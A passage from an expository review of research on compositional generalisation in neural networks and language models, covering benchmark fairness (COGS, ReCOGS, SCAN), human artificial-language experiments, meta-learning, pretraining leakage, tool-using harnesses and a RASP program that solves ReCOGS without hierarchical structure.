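Geiger and colleagues used the same method to build a much harder inference test, with pairs of sentences like "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". The task was to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table learner solves this test perfectly. Four standard networks of the time, trained on the intermediate results as well as the final answers, scored 47–54%. Two networks that combined the sentences along the same tree as the table learner scored 80% and 90%. Missing data can't explain these failures, so Geiger and colleagues attribute them to the architecture of the standard networks.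 Three of the four compress each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing the two, so they can't match the sentences part by part.

If we apply the condition literally to COGS, it is so strict that even the hedgehog test would be unfair. The answer has to name the hedgehog, so "the hedgehog" and "the cat" count as different inputs, and the table learner has no entry for "liked" with "the hedgehog". Moisio and colleagues read the condition more loosely, so that a new noun phrase is fair if its formula has the same form as the formulas of others that have filled that place. The hedgehog test is then fair, but all three structural cases in COGS are still unfair.

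### What makes names easy and modifiers hard

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that this difference explains why models do well on some COGS cases and fail on others. They compare an easy case, with names like "Paula" that occur in training only as single words, to a hard case with modified subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".

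A small Transformer trained from scratch scored 98% on the names in COGS and 92% in ReCOGS, the version with revised formulas. It scored 0% on the modified subjects in COGS and 1% in ReCOGS. It scored 99% and 95% on ordinary test sentences, so it had learned the task itself.

Jabbar and colleagues think that the names require only one inference. The model has to recognise "Paula" as a name, and other names in the training data show it what names can do. With modifiers, no phrase of any kind shows it that a subject can contain "on the table". They tested this account by changing the ReCOGS training data or the model:

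| Change | Test | Score without the change | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paula" has a formula like a verb's | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 3% |
| "Paula" has a formula like a verb's | "Paula" as object | 81% | 19% |
| No name is ever a subject in training | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 22% |
| No name is ever a subject in training | "Paula" as object | 81% | 40% |
| Pretrained T5 replaces the small Transformer | Modified subjects | 1% | 76% |
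| Some training subjects have modifiers with "beside" | Modified subjects | 4% | 87% |

In the first experiment, they replaced the usual formula for a name, `LAMBDA a . Paula ( a )`, with

`LAMBDA a . LAMBDA e . Paula ( e ) AND theme ( e , a )`

This formula has the form of an intransitive verb's meaning, with a place for an event. The drop from 92% to 3% is good evidence that the model had used the formula to work out what kind of word "Paula" is. It does little to show that the model failed to generalise, because "Paula" is a verb in the new training data, so a learner that correctly inferred this from the data would also get the test wrong.

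The second experiment makes the names more like the modifiers by removing all names from the subject position in training. The subject score fell, as expected, but the object score also halved, even though the training data still had plenty of names as objects. Removing sentences also made the training set smaller, and Jabbar and colleagues tried to compensate by training for twice as long. Something other than the missing position may therefore have caused part of the drop in the subject score.

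They also tested whether the difficulty appears in the English sentences themselves. They trained a small network on the ReCOGS sentences without any formulas, then had it predict the missing word in sentences like "Emma ate the cake ___ the table" and "The cake ___ the table burned". Its surprisal, a measure that rises as a word becomes less probable, averaged 0.89 for the first kind and 5.35 for the second. So modified subjects are harder to predict even when the network has no formula to write. This conflicts with a 2022 study by Yao and Koller, which found that the half of a model that reads the sentence learns the withheld structure but the half that writes the formula fails to use it.

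T5's pretraining text surely contained many subjects with modifiers, but no COGS formulas, since its developers described the model a year before COGS came out. Jabbar and colleagues infer that general text made up for the gap in the training data. General text can't always be enough, because T5 failed on almost all sentences with modified subjects in SLOG, which had different formulas and other differences in its training data.

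The experiment with "beside" is the most striking. After training on subjects like "the cake beside the table", the model could also handle "the cake on the table" as a subject. But this changes the test, because the training data now contain the structure and the model only has to recognise that "on" and "in" behave like "beside".

Jabbar and colleagues propose that benchmark designers should specify in advance how a learner could get from the training data to the right answer. If there is no route, or if different routes lead to different answers, the test is not well-posed. A designer can fix this by building an assumption into the learner, for example that subjects and objects are both noun phrases. AM-Parser's fixed algebraic operations play a similar role. The other remedy Jabbar and colleagues propose is to use pretrained models.

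Moisio and colleagues object that these experiments only show that one case is harder than the other. They also note that Geiger and colleagues call their condition sufficient for fairness in one place and a minimal requirement in another. If it is a requirement, it would never be fair to expect a model to interpret a new structure. Yet people can read a sentence that begins "the fact that the hedgehog ate almost the whole cake" and continues for another twenty-odd words about her burrow, even if they have never seen a subject with quite that structure.

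Their own results suggest that the data can support a conclusion without settling it. When they repeated the experiment with phrases like "painting the spaceship", a Transformer got 32% of the hard case right if such phrases occurred in both subjects and objects, but only 0.2% if they occurred only in subjects. Seeing one kind of modifier in both places was evidence that subjects and objects take the same kinds of phrase. Even in their most varied version of COGS, the training data fitted the rule that phrases like "on the table" belong only in objects, but the models had mostly stopped following it.

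### Do people generalise from the same evidence?

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, defend the hard case on different grounds. They accept that the training data fit more than one rule, and say that this ambiguity is deliberate. Psychologists give people ambiguous evidence to find out which rule they prefer. If people reliably choose the rule that COGS rewards, it is fair to ask the same of a model that we want to interpret language as people do.

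To find out what people choose, the researchers invented a language with eight words: five nouns for shapes, two verbs and one adjective. The verb comes first, then the subject, then the object, and the adjective follows its noun. Participants watched short videos of shapes bumping into each other and typed a description of each. During training, they received corrections, and the adjective modified only objects. The test included videos whose descriptions required the adjective to modify the subject.

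In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". Only 26 of the 68 participants learned the language well enough to describe all five repeated training videos correctly, and the analysis covers only those 26. They gave the expected description for 98% of new videos whose descriptions required familiar structures and 88% of those whose descriptions required a modified subject.

English speakers are used to putting "blue" on subjects, so they may have carried the habit over. In the second experiment, the adjective therefore meant that a shape cracked as a result of the collision. In English, this kind of adjective can describe the object, as in "The man wiped the table clean", but not the subject, so "The man wiped the table exhausted" can't mean that the wiping exhausted him. This time 55 of 112 participants learned the language, and they produced the expected modified subjects 68% of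 the time. Among these learners, 47% used the adjective on every subject that needed it, 38% did so sometimes, and 13% never did, as if the language allowed it only on objects.

Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults in such an experiment, unlike a network trained from scratch, already know a language and are practised at picking up patterns from a few examples. They also question whether the second experiment really excluded the influence of English, since participants could have taken the new sentences to mean "The broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English. When asked what the adjective meant, many participants wrote just "broken" or "break". Kim and Smolensky acknowledge that such answers can't show what structure people had in mind.

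The first reply seems right to me, and it limits what the experiments can justify. They support holding a pretrained model to the human standard, since it too has already learned a language, but they provide little evidence about what a network trained only on COGS should do. They are also limited because they used adjectives where COGS uses phrases like "on the table". Kim and Smolensky tried such phrases in pilot studies, but only 10% of participants learned the language.

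The 13% who kept the adjective on objects had learned everything there was to learn from the training videos and chose the more cautious of two rules, but a model that did the same on COGS would score zero.

### Invented instructions

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, tested people on something closer to SCAN. Participants learned to turn made-up words into rows of coloured circles. Four words stood for single colours. For example, "dax" could be red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three more words were functions, and participants saw two examples of each before the test:

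| Word | What it does | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | "dax fep" is red red red | 88% |
| blicket | Puts the second colour between two of the first | "wif blicket dax" is green red green | 83% |
| kiki | Reverses the order of the parts on either side | "dax kiki lug" is blue red | 86% |
| Several together | | "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue green red green | 76% |

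The examples stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them. On instructions longer than any they had studied, they were still right 72.5% of the time. These figures leave out people who failed attention checks or did not get through the study phase. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples got at most 2.5% of the test instructions right.

People's mistakes followed patterns. In 24% of errors, they translated each word into exactly one circle, as though "fep" were the name of another colour. When they got "kiki" wrong, they often joined the right pieces without reversing their order.

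Lake and colleagues suspected that the same habits were helping people to learn, so they ran two more experiments with no right answers. In one, participants learned that "dax" is red and had to guess what "zup" is. With only red and blue to choose from, 18 of 22 answered with a single blue circle, and 2 more gave another answer that wasn't plain red. People followed this pattern less strictly when they had more colours available or had seen counterexamples. In the other experiment, participants interpreted seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", without any examples, and 17 of 29 gave every word its own single colour and kept the colours in the order of the words.

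The data in that last experiment don't determine a right answer, yet most people agreed. Their shared assumptions make a few examples enough in the main task, but also mislead them about words like "kiki", where the circles don't follow the order of the words.

### A network that practises on 100,000 languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a Transformer to behave like these participants. They generated 100,000 small tasks, each with its own random rules for turning words into colours. In each task, the network received up to 14 solved examples and was trained to answer a new instruction. Because the meaning of a word such as "dax" changed from task to task, the network couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to learn how to work them out from the examples. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning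 to learn.

The target was the correct answer for 80% of the instructions. For the other 20%, Lake and Baroni substituted human-like mistakes, half of them word-by-word translations and half made by a process that could mix up a function's arguments. They chose the 80/20 split because people had been right 80.7% of the time overall.

They then froze the weights and tested the network on the task that people had done, having kept that task's rules out of training. The network from the best training run got everything right when they took its most probable answers. When they sampled its answers instead, accuracy was 82.4%, and 77.8% on longer outputs. A Transformer of the same design, trained only on the 14 examples, got none of the test instructions right.

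The network's match with people's overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because its training targets included errors at almost exactly the human rate. The kinds of error matched less well, with word-by-word translations making up 56% of the network's mistakes and 24% of people's. A hand-written program that applied the correct rules but made the same sorts of mistakes predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network had a clearer advantage over the program on the task with no examples, where it learned from some participants' answers and predicted those of others.

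This is still strong evidence against the claim that an ordinary network can't generalise systematically, but it reveals less about the network's own bias. The random rules came from a single template, and every set ended with the same rule, which joined the results from left to right. Left-to-right order is one of the preferences people showed when they had no examples. The network learned this preference from the training data, where Lake and Baroni had put it. They themselves describe both the systematic generalisation and the human biases as things the network acquired from data.

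Practice on different tasks would have produced a different bias. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with networks that learn to sort pictures. If every practice task groups objects by shape, the network will favour shape in the next task, and the same holds for colour. We could presumably train a network in the same way on thousands of invented languages in which modifiers stay wherever they first appeared, and it would then fail the hard COGS case systematically.

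Lake and Baroni also had to adapt the method for COGS. They repeatedly shuffled the meanings of words within hand-picked classes, such as common nouns and names. This gave the network practice in treating one noun like another, which is most of what the hedgehog test requires. The error rate on the 18 lexical cases fell from 6% to under 1%, but on the three structural cases it was 100%. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) likewise describes the SCAN and COGS tests in that study as lexical. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, but that it won't by itself let a network generalise beyond them.

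So practice can supply the bias that a test was meant to detect. A network that has practised is the wrong one to test if we want to know which rules a Transformer is biased towards before any training, but it is suitable for testing whether a trained system can learn a new language from a few examples. We likewise accept adults' results on such tests even though they spent their childhood learning to talk, although Lake and Baroni don't claim that children learn by working through thousands of random grammars.

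### What a failure means

On a well-posed test, the training data and the stated assumptions leave only one right answer. A model that fails had enough information to find that answer, though we may still need to work out why it failed. The cause could be the architecture, too little training or trouble with the notation. Geiger and colleagues' inference test is the clearest example, because another learner solved it perfectly from the same data.

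When a test is not well-posed, a failure may only show that the model prefers a different rule from the designer's. The errors can help distinguish this from confusion. If they consistently follow a rule that fits the training data, like the one that would put the fish on the mat in SLOG, the model has generalised, but not as the designer intended. Errors that follow no rule would be better evidence that the model can't combine the parts.

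If a model succeeds on a test whose training data do not settle the right answer, it must have had a bias towards that answer, from its design or from earlier training.

The same test items can also be well-posed for one learner and not for another. In English, "The cake on the table burned" clearly means that the cake burned, so a language model that has learned English makes a mistake if it answers that the table did. But the COGS training set has modifiers only on objects. If a network trained from scratch on COGS fails on this sentence, we learn that it lacks an English speaker's assumptions about noun phrases. The score alone doesn't show whether the network would combine the meanings correctly if it had those assumptions.

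## Pretrained models and the problem of knowing what is new

A model that has learned English from the web has something like an English speaker's assumptions about noun phrases, so it seems fair to expect it to interpret "The cake on the table burned". But the same training makes it hard to say which combinations are new to it. COGS never uses "hedgehog" as an object in its 24,155 training examples, but T5 had already been trained on a trillion tokens of web text.

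Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that pretraining undermines the design of COGS because the withheld words have probably occurred in the withheld roles, and have almost certainly occurred far more often than in the single training example that COGS allows them. They draw a comparison with Jean Berko's 1958 "wug test", which introduces a made-up creature called a wug and asks what two of them are called. Anyone who answers "wugs" must be using a rule for plurals, whereas if the creature were a slug, the answer "slugs" could come from memory.

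The obvious way to check whether a test sentence is new to a model is to search the pretraining text, but many developers don't publish it. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) note in *CompoST* that even published pretraining text is so large that it is hard to search for anything except exact strings. Such a search may find no match for "The baby liked the hedgehog" even if the text has thousands of other sentences with a hedgehog as object.

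Researchers have made more progress with CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested only combinations of concepts that were absent from the pretraining data, and could predict performance from how often each concept appeared there. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, built a synthetic dataset, so they knew what the models had been trained on. Accuracy fell steadily from familiar pairings to new ones, so a benchmark that mixes the two will make these models look better at generalising than they are.

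### Replacing the hedgehog

Kim and colleagues kept the structure of COGS and replaced the withheld words. In one version, they used strings of letters such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw", and confirmed by search that none occurred in T5's pretraining text. In the other, they added a new token to T5's vocabulary for each word. T5 splits "bahufowu" into shorter pieces that it learned in pretraining, whereas a new token starts with a list of numbers that pretraining never adjusted.

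They also wrote 12,000 test sentences that use the replaced words in familiar roles. If the training data contain "The bahufowu ate the cake", these sentences include "The bahufowu ate the donut". A model that fails on them has trouble with the word itself, whatever its role.

| Form of the withheld words | All COGS cases | Lexical cases only | Same words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
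| Letter strings (four kinds) | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens, random starting numbers | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New tokens, average of existing numbers | 6% | 7% | 38% |

T5's overall score fell by 14 to 19 points with letter strings and by at least 51 points with new tokens. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

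With letter strings, however, T5 did at least as well on new roles as on familiar ones. This suggests that T5 scored lower because the words were strange, not because it couldn't use them in a new role, though the comparison is rough because the two sets contain different kinds of sentences.

The new tokens did cause a specific problem with new roles, where T5 scored 37% compared with 79% on familiar ones. But leakage can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining made T5 worse at this version of the task. A smaller T5 scored 75% with no pretraining and 28% with all of it. If the only effect of new tokens were to take away leaked knowledge, the pretrained model should have done about as well as the untrained one. More likely, its weights had adapted to the tokens it was trained with and coped badly with random numbers. (The trend in between was uneven, with 52% after 50 million tokens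 of pretraining and 79% after 100 million.)

These results are better evidence about systematicity than about leakage. T5 had learned every training example that introduced the replaced words, and the versions of the dataset differ only in the form of those words. Kim and colleagues argue that a system that applied rules to symbols would do about equally well on all the versions. T5 didn't, so its ability to handle a word in a new role depended on which word it was.

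Sun and colleagues repeated the letter-string experiment on GeoQuery and SCAN. Pretrained models did much worse with the new words, but models trained from scratch did not. We would expect this second result, since every English word is an arbitrary string to a model trained from scratch.

### Do sentences without formulas count as leakage?

Kim and colleagues argue that pretraining changes what COGS tests, even though T5's pretraining text contains no COGS formulas. The original question was whether a learner who understands "X saw Y" can also interpret "Y saw X" without ever having come across it. To answer that, we have to keep "Y saw X" from the learner entirely, even as a bare sentence with no formula. T5 may have met "fed the hedgehog" many times in pretraining. One could argue that the test is still intact, because T5 has never had to write a formula with the hedgehog as theme and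 the fine-tuning data still withhold that. Kim and colleagues reply that if only the fine-tuning data have a gap, the test shows whether a model can adapt to a new task in which some words are unevenly distributed.

The reply is convincing for lexical cases. To handle "hedgehog", a model mostly needs to recognise that it behaves like "cat", and ordinary sentences supply that information. Structural cases seem to need more. Pretraining helped T5 with modified subjects when Jabbar and colleagues tested it on ReCOGS, but it hardly helped in SLOG, so a structural test can still be difficult after leakage.

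The argument that the test is intact also depends on no formulas having leaked into the training text. That is a safe assumption for T5, which is older than COGS, but less safe for newer models, because SCAN, COGS and CFQ have been public for years and may be in the text those models were trained on, along with the answers.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on four of the standard tests. They first used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the reference answers token by token. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model generated eight answers to each training question and was trained to make those that matched the reference more likely.

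| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, with reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, three high-divergence splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

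A second kind of reward, which gave partial credit for the right symbols and the right pattern, produced similar results, though it raised Llama's score on SCAN's length split to 23.4%.

The clearest progress is on CFQ, where networks trained from scratch averaged 15–19% in 2019. On COGS, the two models scored about the same as T5, although they are more than thirty times larger than the T5 that Kim and colleagues used. A model could also score 81–84% while failing every structural case. On SCAN's length split, the two models were at most about three points ahead of the best recurrent networks of 2017, which reached 20.8%. On "turn left", both models scored below those networks' 90.3%.

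The length scores look less dismal when we examine the wrong answers. After training with partial credit, Llama got only 23% of the sequences completely right, but it matched the reference pattern at 92% of positions on average. The wrong sequences must therefore have matched at about 90% of positions on average. Most of the failures were long, largely correct sequences with some wrong steps.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made Llama better at choosing among answers it could already produce. After supervised training, Llama got 11% of the length split right with one attempt, and 24% when any of ten attempts could count. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, it got 24% right by either measure.

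CompoST tests a similar skill with questions about real people and places. The model must translate each question into a query that a computer can run on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. One example from Schmidt and colleagues asks for "the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson and parent of Malia Obama".

The training data contain smaller questions that together supply every part of the larger ones. The smaller questions have up to 75% of the relations in the full question on the easy level, 50% on the medium level and 25% on the hard level, with a minimum of two relations. Schmidt and colleagues run the model's query and compare its results with the correct ones, so any query that returns the correct results earns full marks. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra results.

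The best scores, all from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, were 0.45 on the easy level, 0.26 on the medium level and 0.09 on the hard level. When the prompt also contained solved smaller questions with all the necessary parts, the best scores were 0.57, 0.55 and 0.51. The gap between levels nearly disappeared, which suggests that these models were better at combining parts given in the prompt than parts they had to recall from fine-tuning. However, in this version they had also been trained on longer questions.

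Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. In the example, "parent of Malia Obama" can describe either the person we are looking for or that person's spouse. Both readings lead to Barack Obama, but in a question with nine relations, alternative readings could easily have different answers. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that their results don't justify assuming that language models work compositionally. They may be right about the models they tested, which were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and three models with 7 to 14 billion.

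All the models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published scores on these tests for the strongest current models, so we can't infer the limits of current AI from these results.

### Invented languages and arbitrary symbols

If we can't find out what a model was trained on, we can try to invent a test that can't have been in its training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. The title refers to the view that language models only recombine surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. The researchers gave models English descriptions of the rules of fictional languages, with no examples of correct output, and asked them to write in those languages. They chose rules that conflict with the patterns of ordinary text, so that copying those patterns would usually lead to a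 wrong answer.

They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo-2, and a version of Llama 3 without instruction training, running each task 50 times per model. There were three families of task:

- Stories: one prompt asked for an ordinary English story. A second listed rare letter pairs but still asked for ordinary English, and a third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it.
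- Double verbs: the model had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning.
- Translation: the model had to translate between two invented systems while following about 15 rules at once. In the first system, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" marked past, present and future. In the second, "-jx" was past, "-kz" present and "-qw" future, so that keeping the ending would change the tense.

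For three of the models, the researchers removed commentary around the stories before counting. In these stories, the median share of letter pairs that were rare was 57–71% when the prompt asked for the new language, but only about 0.2–2% when it merely listed the rare pairs. Simply having the pairs in the prompt therefore can't explain their use. Llama, whose output was not cleaned this way, showed no clear difference between the two prompts. In the double-verb task, every model chose less closely related verbs under the stricter rule.

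The hardest translation task used digits and punctuation, and its answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the answer key, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen sometimes produced the exact answer.

Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. This evidence makes recall a very unlikely explanation for a correct translation, though it doesn't prove that the models' training data contained nothing similar.

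The strongest evidence that models can follow complex rules comes from outputs that match the answer key exactly. On the easier translation task, the researchers report that every model's output was closer to the key than random strings were, but a model could achieve this just by repeating endings from the prompt. The study also measures something different from COGS, because the models received the rules in English and didn't have to infer them from examples. They could also use everything they had already learned about tense, kinship and translation. The study is therefore good evidence that models can apply unfamiliar rules, but weak evidence about whether they would have found those rules themselves.

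With arbitrary symbols, a model can use less of this earlier knowledge, and we still control the task's structure. Kim and colleagues use letter strings, and the Personal Relation Task uses letters to stand for people and relations. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) uses no words. Its tasks apply sequences of transformations, such as rotating or moving, to coloured shapes on a grid. The 28 transformations give more than 17 million possible sequences of five, so it is easy to test a model on sequences it has not seen.

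In a paper last revised in February 2026, researchers mainly tested small networks trained from scratch, because the training data of large pretrained models are often secret. These networks handled familiar sequences well but failed consistently on new ones. The researchers report similar failures in the frontier models they tried.

However, using arbitrary symbols ensures only that the symbols themselves are new. A pretrained model has processed plenty of text about rotation and reflection, and COGITAO takes its format from ARC, a well-known set of grid puzzles, so some models may have been trained on similar tasks. The results with "bahufowu" also suggest that an unfamiliar symbol can be difficult in itself, even in a role where the model has already encountered it.

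### Writing the rule as a program

Xu and colleagues show the model every example, rather than withholding some, and ask for a Python program that describes the rule behind them. Leakage of individual combinations then matters much less, because the task tests whether the model can find a rule that treats the parts separately.

In their task, the input is a string of four letters and the output is a grid of 16 cells, each containing a dot or a star. Each position in the string has two possible letters, so there are 16 possible inputs. The letter in each position determines four cells of the grid, and changing it changes all four.

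To score a program, the researchers work out the lookup table that it amounts to and count the letters and cells in that table. A program that has found the rule needs eight entries, one for each possible letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells. Its size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that just lists the examples needs 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells, and its size is 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every wrong output adds 20 to the size, because the table would need another full entry to correct it. The score is

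`100 × (320 − size) / 280`

with anything below 0 counted as 0. The perfect program scores 100 and the list scores 0. A compact program that gets two outputs wrong has a size of 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 and scores about 86.

In the row layout, the first letter determines the first row of the grid, the second letter the second row, and so on. In the random layout, each letter determines four cells scattered across the grid. The eleven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and these are their average scores over 30 different rules for each layout:

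| Model | Row layout | Random layout |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-Plus | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The random layout is as compositional as the row layout, and the examples determine the rule just as completely. If two inputs differ in one letter, the cells that change are the ones that letter controls. The models seem to have relied on the layout to find the structure. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 89.8 to 26.5 even when whole rows were kept together and only the matching of letters to rows was shuffled.

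Models failed on the random layout in different ways. The programs that o3-mini wrote were almost always correct but had an average size of 318, so it was mostly listing examples. GPT-4o wrote much shorter programs that got nearly all 16 outputs wrong. When Xu and colleagues described the random rules in English to four models, they wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time, so poor programming doesn't explain the scores of at least those four.

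A low score for a model's programs doesn't show that the model can't generalise, though. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave models eight of the examples and asked for the outputs for new inputs. On the row layout, Qwen-Max got every output right, although its programs had scored 46.7. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, got 30% right on the random layout, where its programs scored 0. Like most English speakers with English grammar, a model can evidently produce correct answers without being able to write down a compact rule for them.

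### When a model can write code and call copies of itself

Many models now work inside software that can run the programs they write. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied what happens when such software also lets a model hand parts of a task to other copies of itself.

Suppose a model has to sort thousands of short texts into categories and answer a question about the totals. Normally, all the texts would go into its input. In the system that worked best in the study, the software stores them outside the input, and the model writes a program that divides them into batches, asks a copy of the model to label the texts in each batch, and counts the labels. With eight times as many texts, the program makes about eight times as many calls, but each call looks like the ones before. No single call has to deal with anything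 unfamiliar, even though the whole task is new.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, with and without this software, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the software, its performance on the long versions closely followed that in training. Without it, the model often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. Running code was enough for tasks with a purely mechanical solution, such as following links in a network, but the model needed the copies when it also had to interpret each piece of text.

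What the model learned also carried over to new subjects. For example, training it to find texts in a similar writing style helped it find analogous mathematics problems. But the researchers had chosen pairs of tasks that could be divided up in the same way, so this is no evidence that the model could find a new kind of division when it needed one.

These results make it important to specify which system is being tested. With access to code, a model could solve SCAN's length split by writing a short program with one rule for "twice", one for "and" and so on. The program would produce 48 actions as reliably as 22. That would satisfy anyone who wanted a robot to follow commands, and it would be fair to say that the model and the software together generalise systematically. But programming languages are compositional by design, and the program would apply the rules to longer commands. The model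 would find the rules and write them down, which is close to what Xu and colleagues measure. To test whether the network itself can apply the rules to longer commands, we have to make it answer without running code, as Fu and Liu did.

Comparisons with people require the same care, because people also do better with aids. Participants in the experiment with "dax" and "fep" could look at the examples throughout the test, and a pencil would probably help most people with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". A model that can run programs has a much more powerful aid than either, so its score on long or deeply nested sentences isn't comparable with the score of someone who has to work everything out in their head.

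## Right answers and the processes behind them

Suppose we ask a language model to add 10 to 699 and double the result, and it answers 1418. It may have calculated 709 and doubled it, or doubled 699 to get 1398 and added 20. Or it may have memorised the answer from its training data. We can check for memorisation by trying other numbers. But both calculations give the same result for every number, so right answers alone can't show which one the model used.

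Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of systematicity. Behavioural systematicity is a pattern in a model's answers. For example, a model that correctly interprets "the baby liked the hedgehog" also correctly interprets "the hedgehog liked the baby". Representational systematicity is structure in the internal states that produce those answers. A model might represent the hedgehog the same way in both sentences and represent who likes whom separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn used behaviour as evidence for a claim about representations.

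### What success and failure show

Vegner and colleagues call a test valid if a model can pass it only by using the ability the test is meant to measure. Success on an invalid test shows very little. In their example from animal psychology, researchers tested whether animals understand "same" and "different" by showing them two identical shapes and letting them choose a matching pair. Some animals responded only to how much variety there was among the items.

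Language tests can have the same flaw. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) turned COGS into questions with English answers, such as "The cake on the plate burned. What was burned?" On modified subjects, T5 scored 100% and BART scored 99%, though both scored 0% when they had to write the sentence's logical formula. The right answer was always all the words before the verb, so the models could have copied it without working out the phrase's structure.

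Success on a valid test is much better evidence. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that a successful model must have systematic representations, but Vegner and colleagues think proving this requires looking inside the model. Finding a model that behaved systematically without such representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

A model may fail a valid test because it lacks systematic representations, or because it has them but can't use them. For example, an early layer may represent a sentence correctly, but a later layer may fail to use that representation. Psychologists have a similar problem with infants, who may know that a hidden toy still exists but not show it because they are distracted.

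All of this depends on knowing whether a test is valid, and it is easy to overlook a way of passing.

### A program that solves ReCOGS without building trees

The grammar behind COGS is hierarchical, meaning it builds phrases out of smaller ones. In "The cake on the table burned", it first combines "the cake" with "on the table" and then makes the whole phrase the subject. It is natural to assume that a network must do something similar to get the formula right.

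Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, showed that it doesn't have to, by writing a program that skips this step. The program is in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a Transformer can do, such as using attention to find a particular word. This is roughly how it works:

1. Look up the possible classes of each word, such as noun, preposition or type of verb.
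2. Compare the sentence with 19 fixed patterns. One is "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, noun phrase", which fits "Jane gave John the cake".
3. When looking for who did what to whom, ignore any noun that comes after a preposition like "on" or "in".
4. Write the next symbol of the formula, then run the program again with that symbol added, until the formula is complete.

For "The cake on the table burned", the program ignores "the table". That leaves "the cake burned", which fits the pattern "noun phrase, verb", so the program identifies the cake as what burned. The program never forms the phrase "the cake on the table". It also has no special rules for nesting, because the loop in the last step can keep adding phrases to the formula one after another.

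Bruns tested it on the version of ReCOGS that numbers variables by word position, and compared it with small Transformers trained from scratch:

| Structural case | Bruns's program | Trained Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Modified subjects | 92.2% | 19.7% |
| Nested phrases like "in the bottle on the table" | 100% | 40.2% |
| Nested "that" clauses | 100% | 52.4% |

The program also scored 100% on the ordinary test and on all 18 lexical cases. A high score on ReCOGS is therefore not evidence that a model builds hierarchical structure. Bruns reports preliminary results for the original COGS that support the same conclusion. SLOG would probably be harder to solve this way, because some of its sentences have clauses nested in the middle, but Bruns didn't try it.

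The perfect lexical scores are less impressive than they look, because the program's dictionary already lists "hedgehog" as a noun and its patterns treat all nouns alike. It had nothing to learn about using the word as a grammatical object. Bruns also wrote the rules by hand, so the program shows what a Transformer can compute, not what training will produce. The trained Transformers' scores show how different these can be. Bruns concludes that the problem is learning rather than capability.

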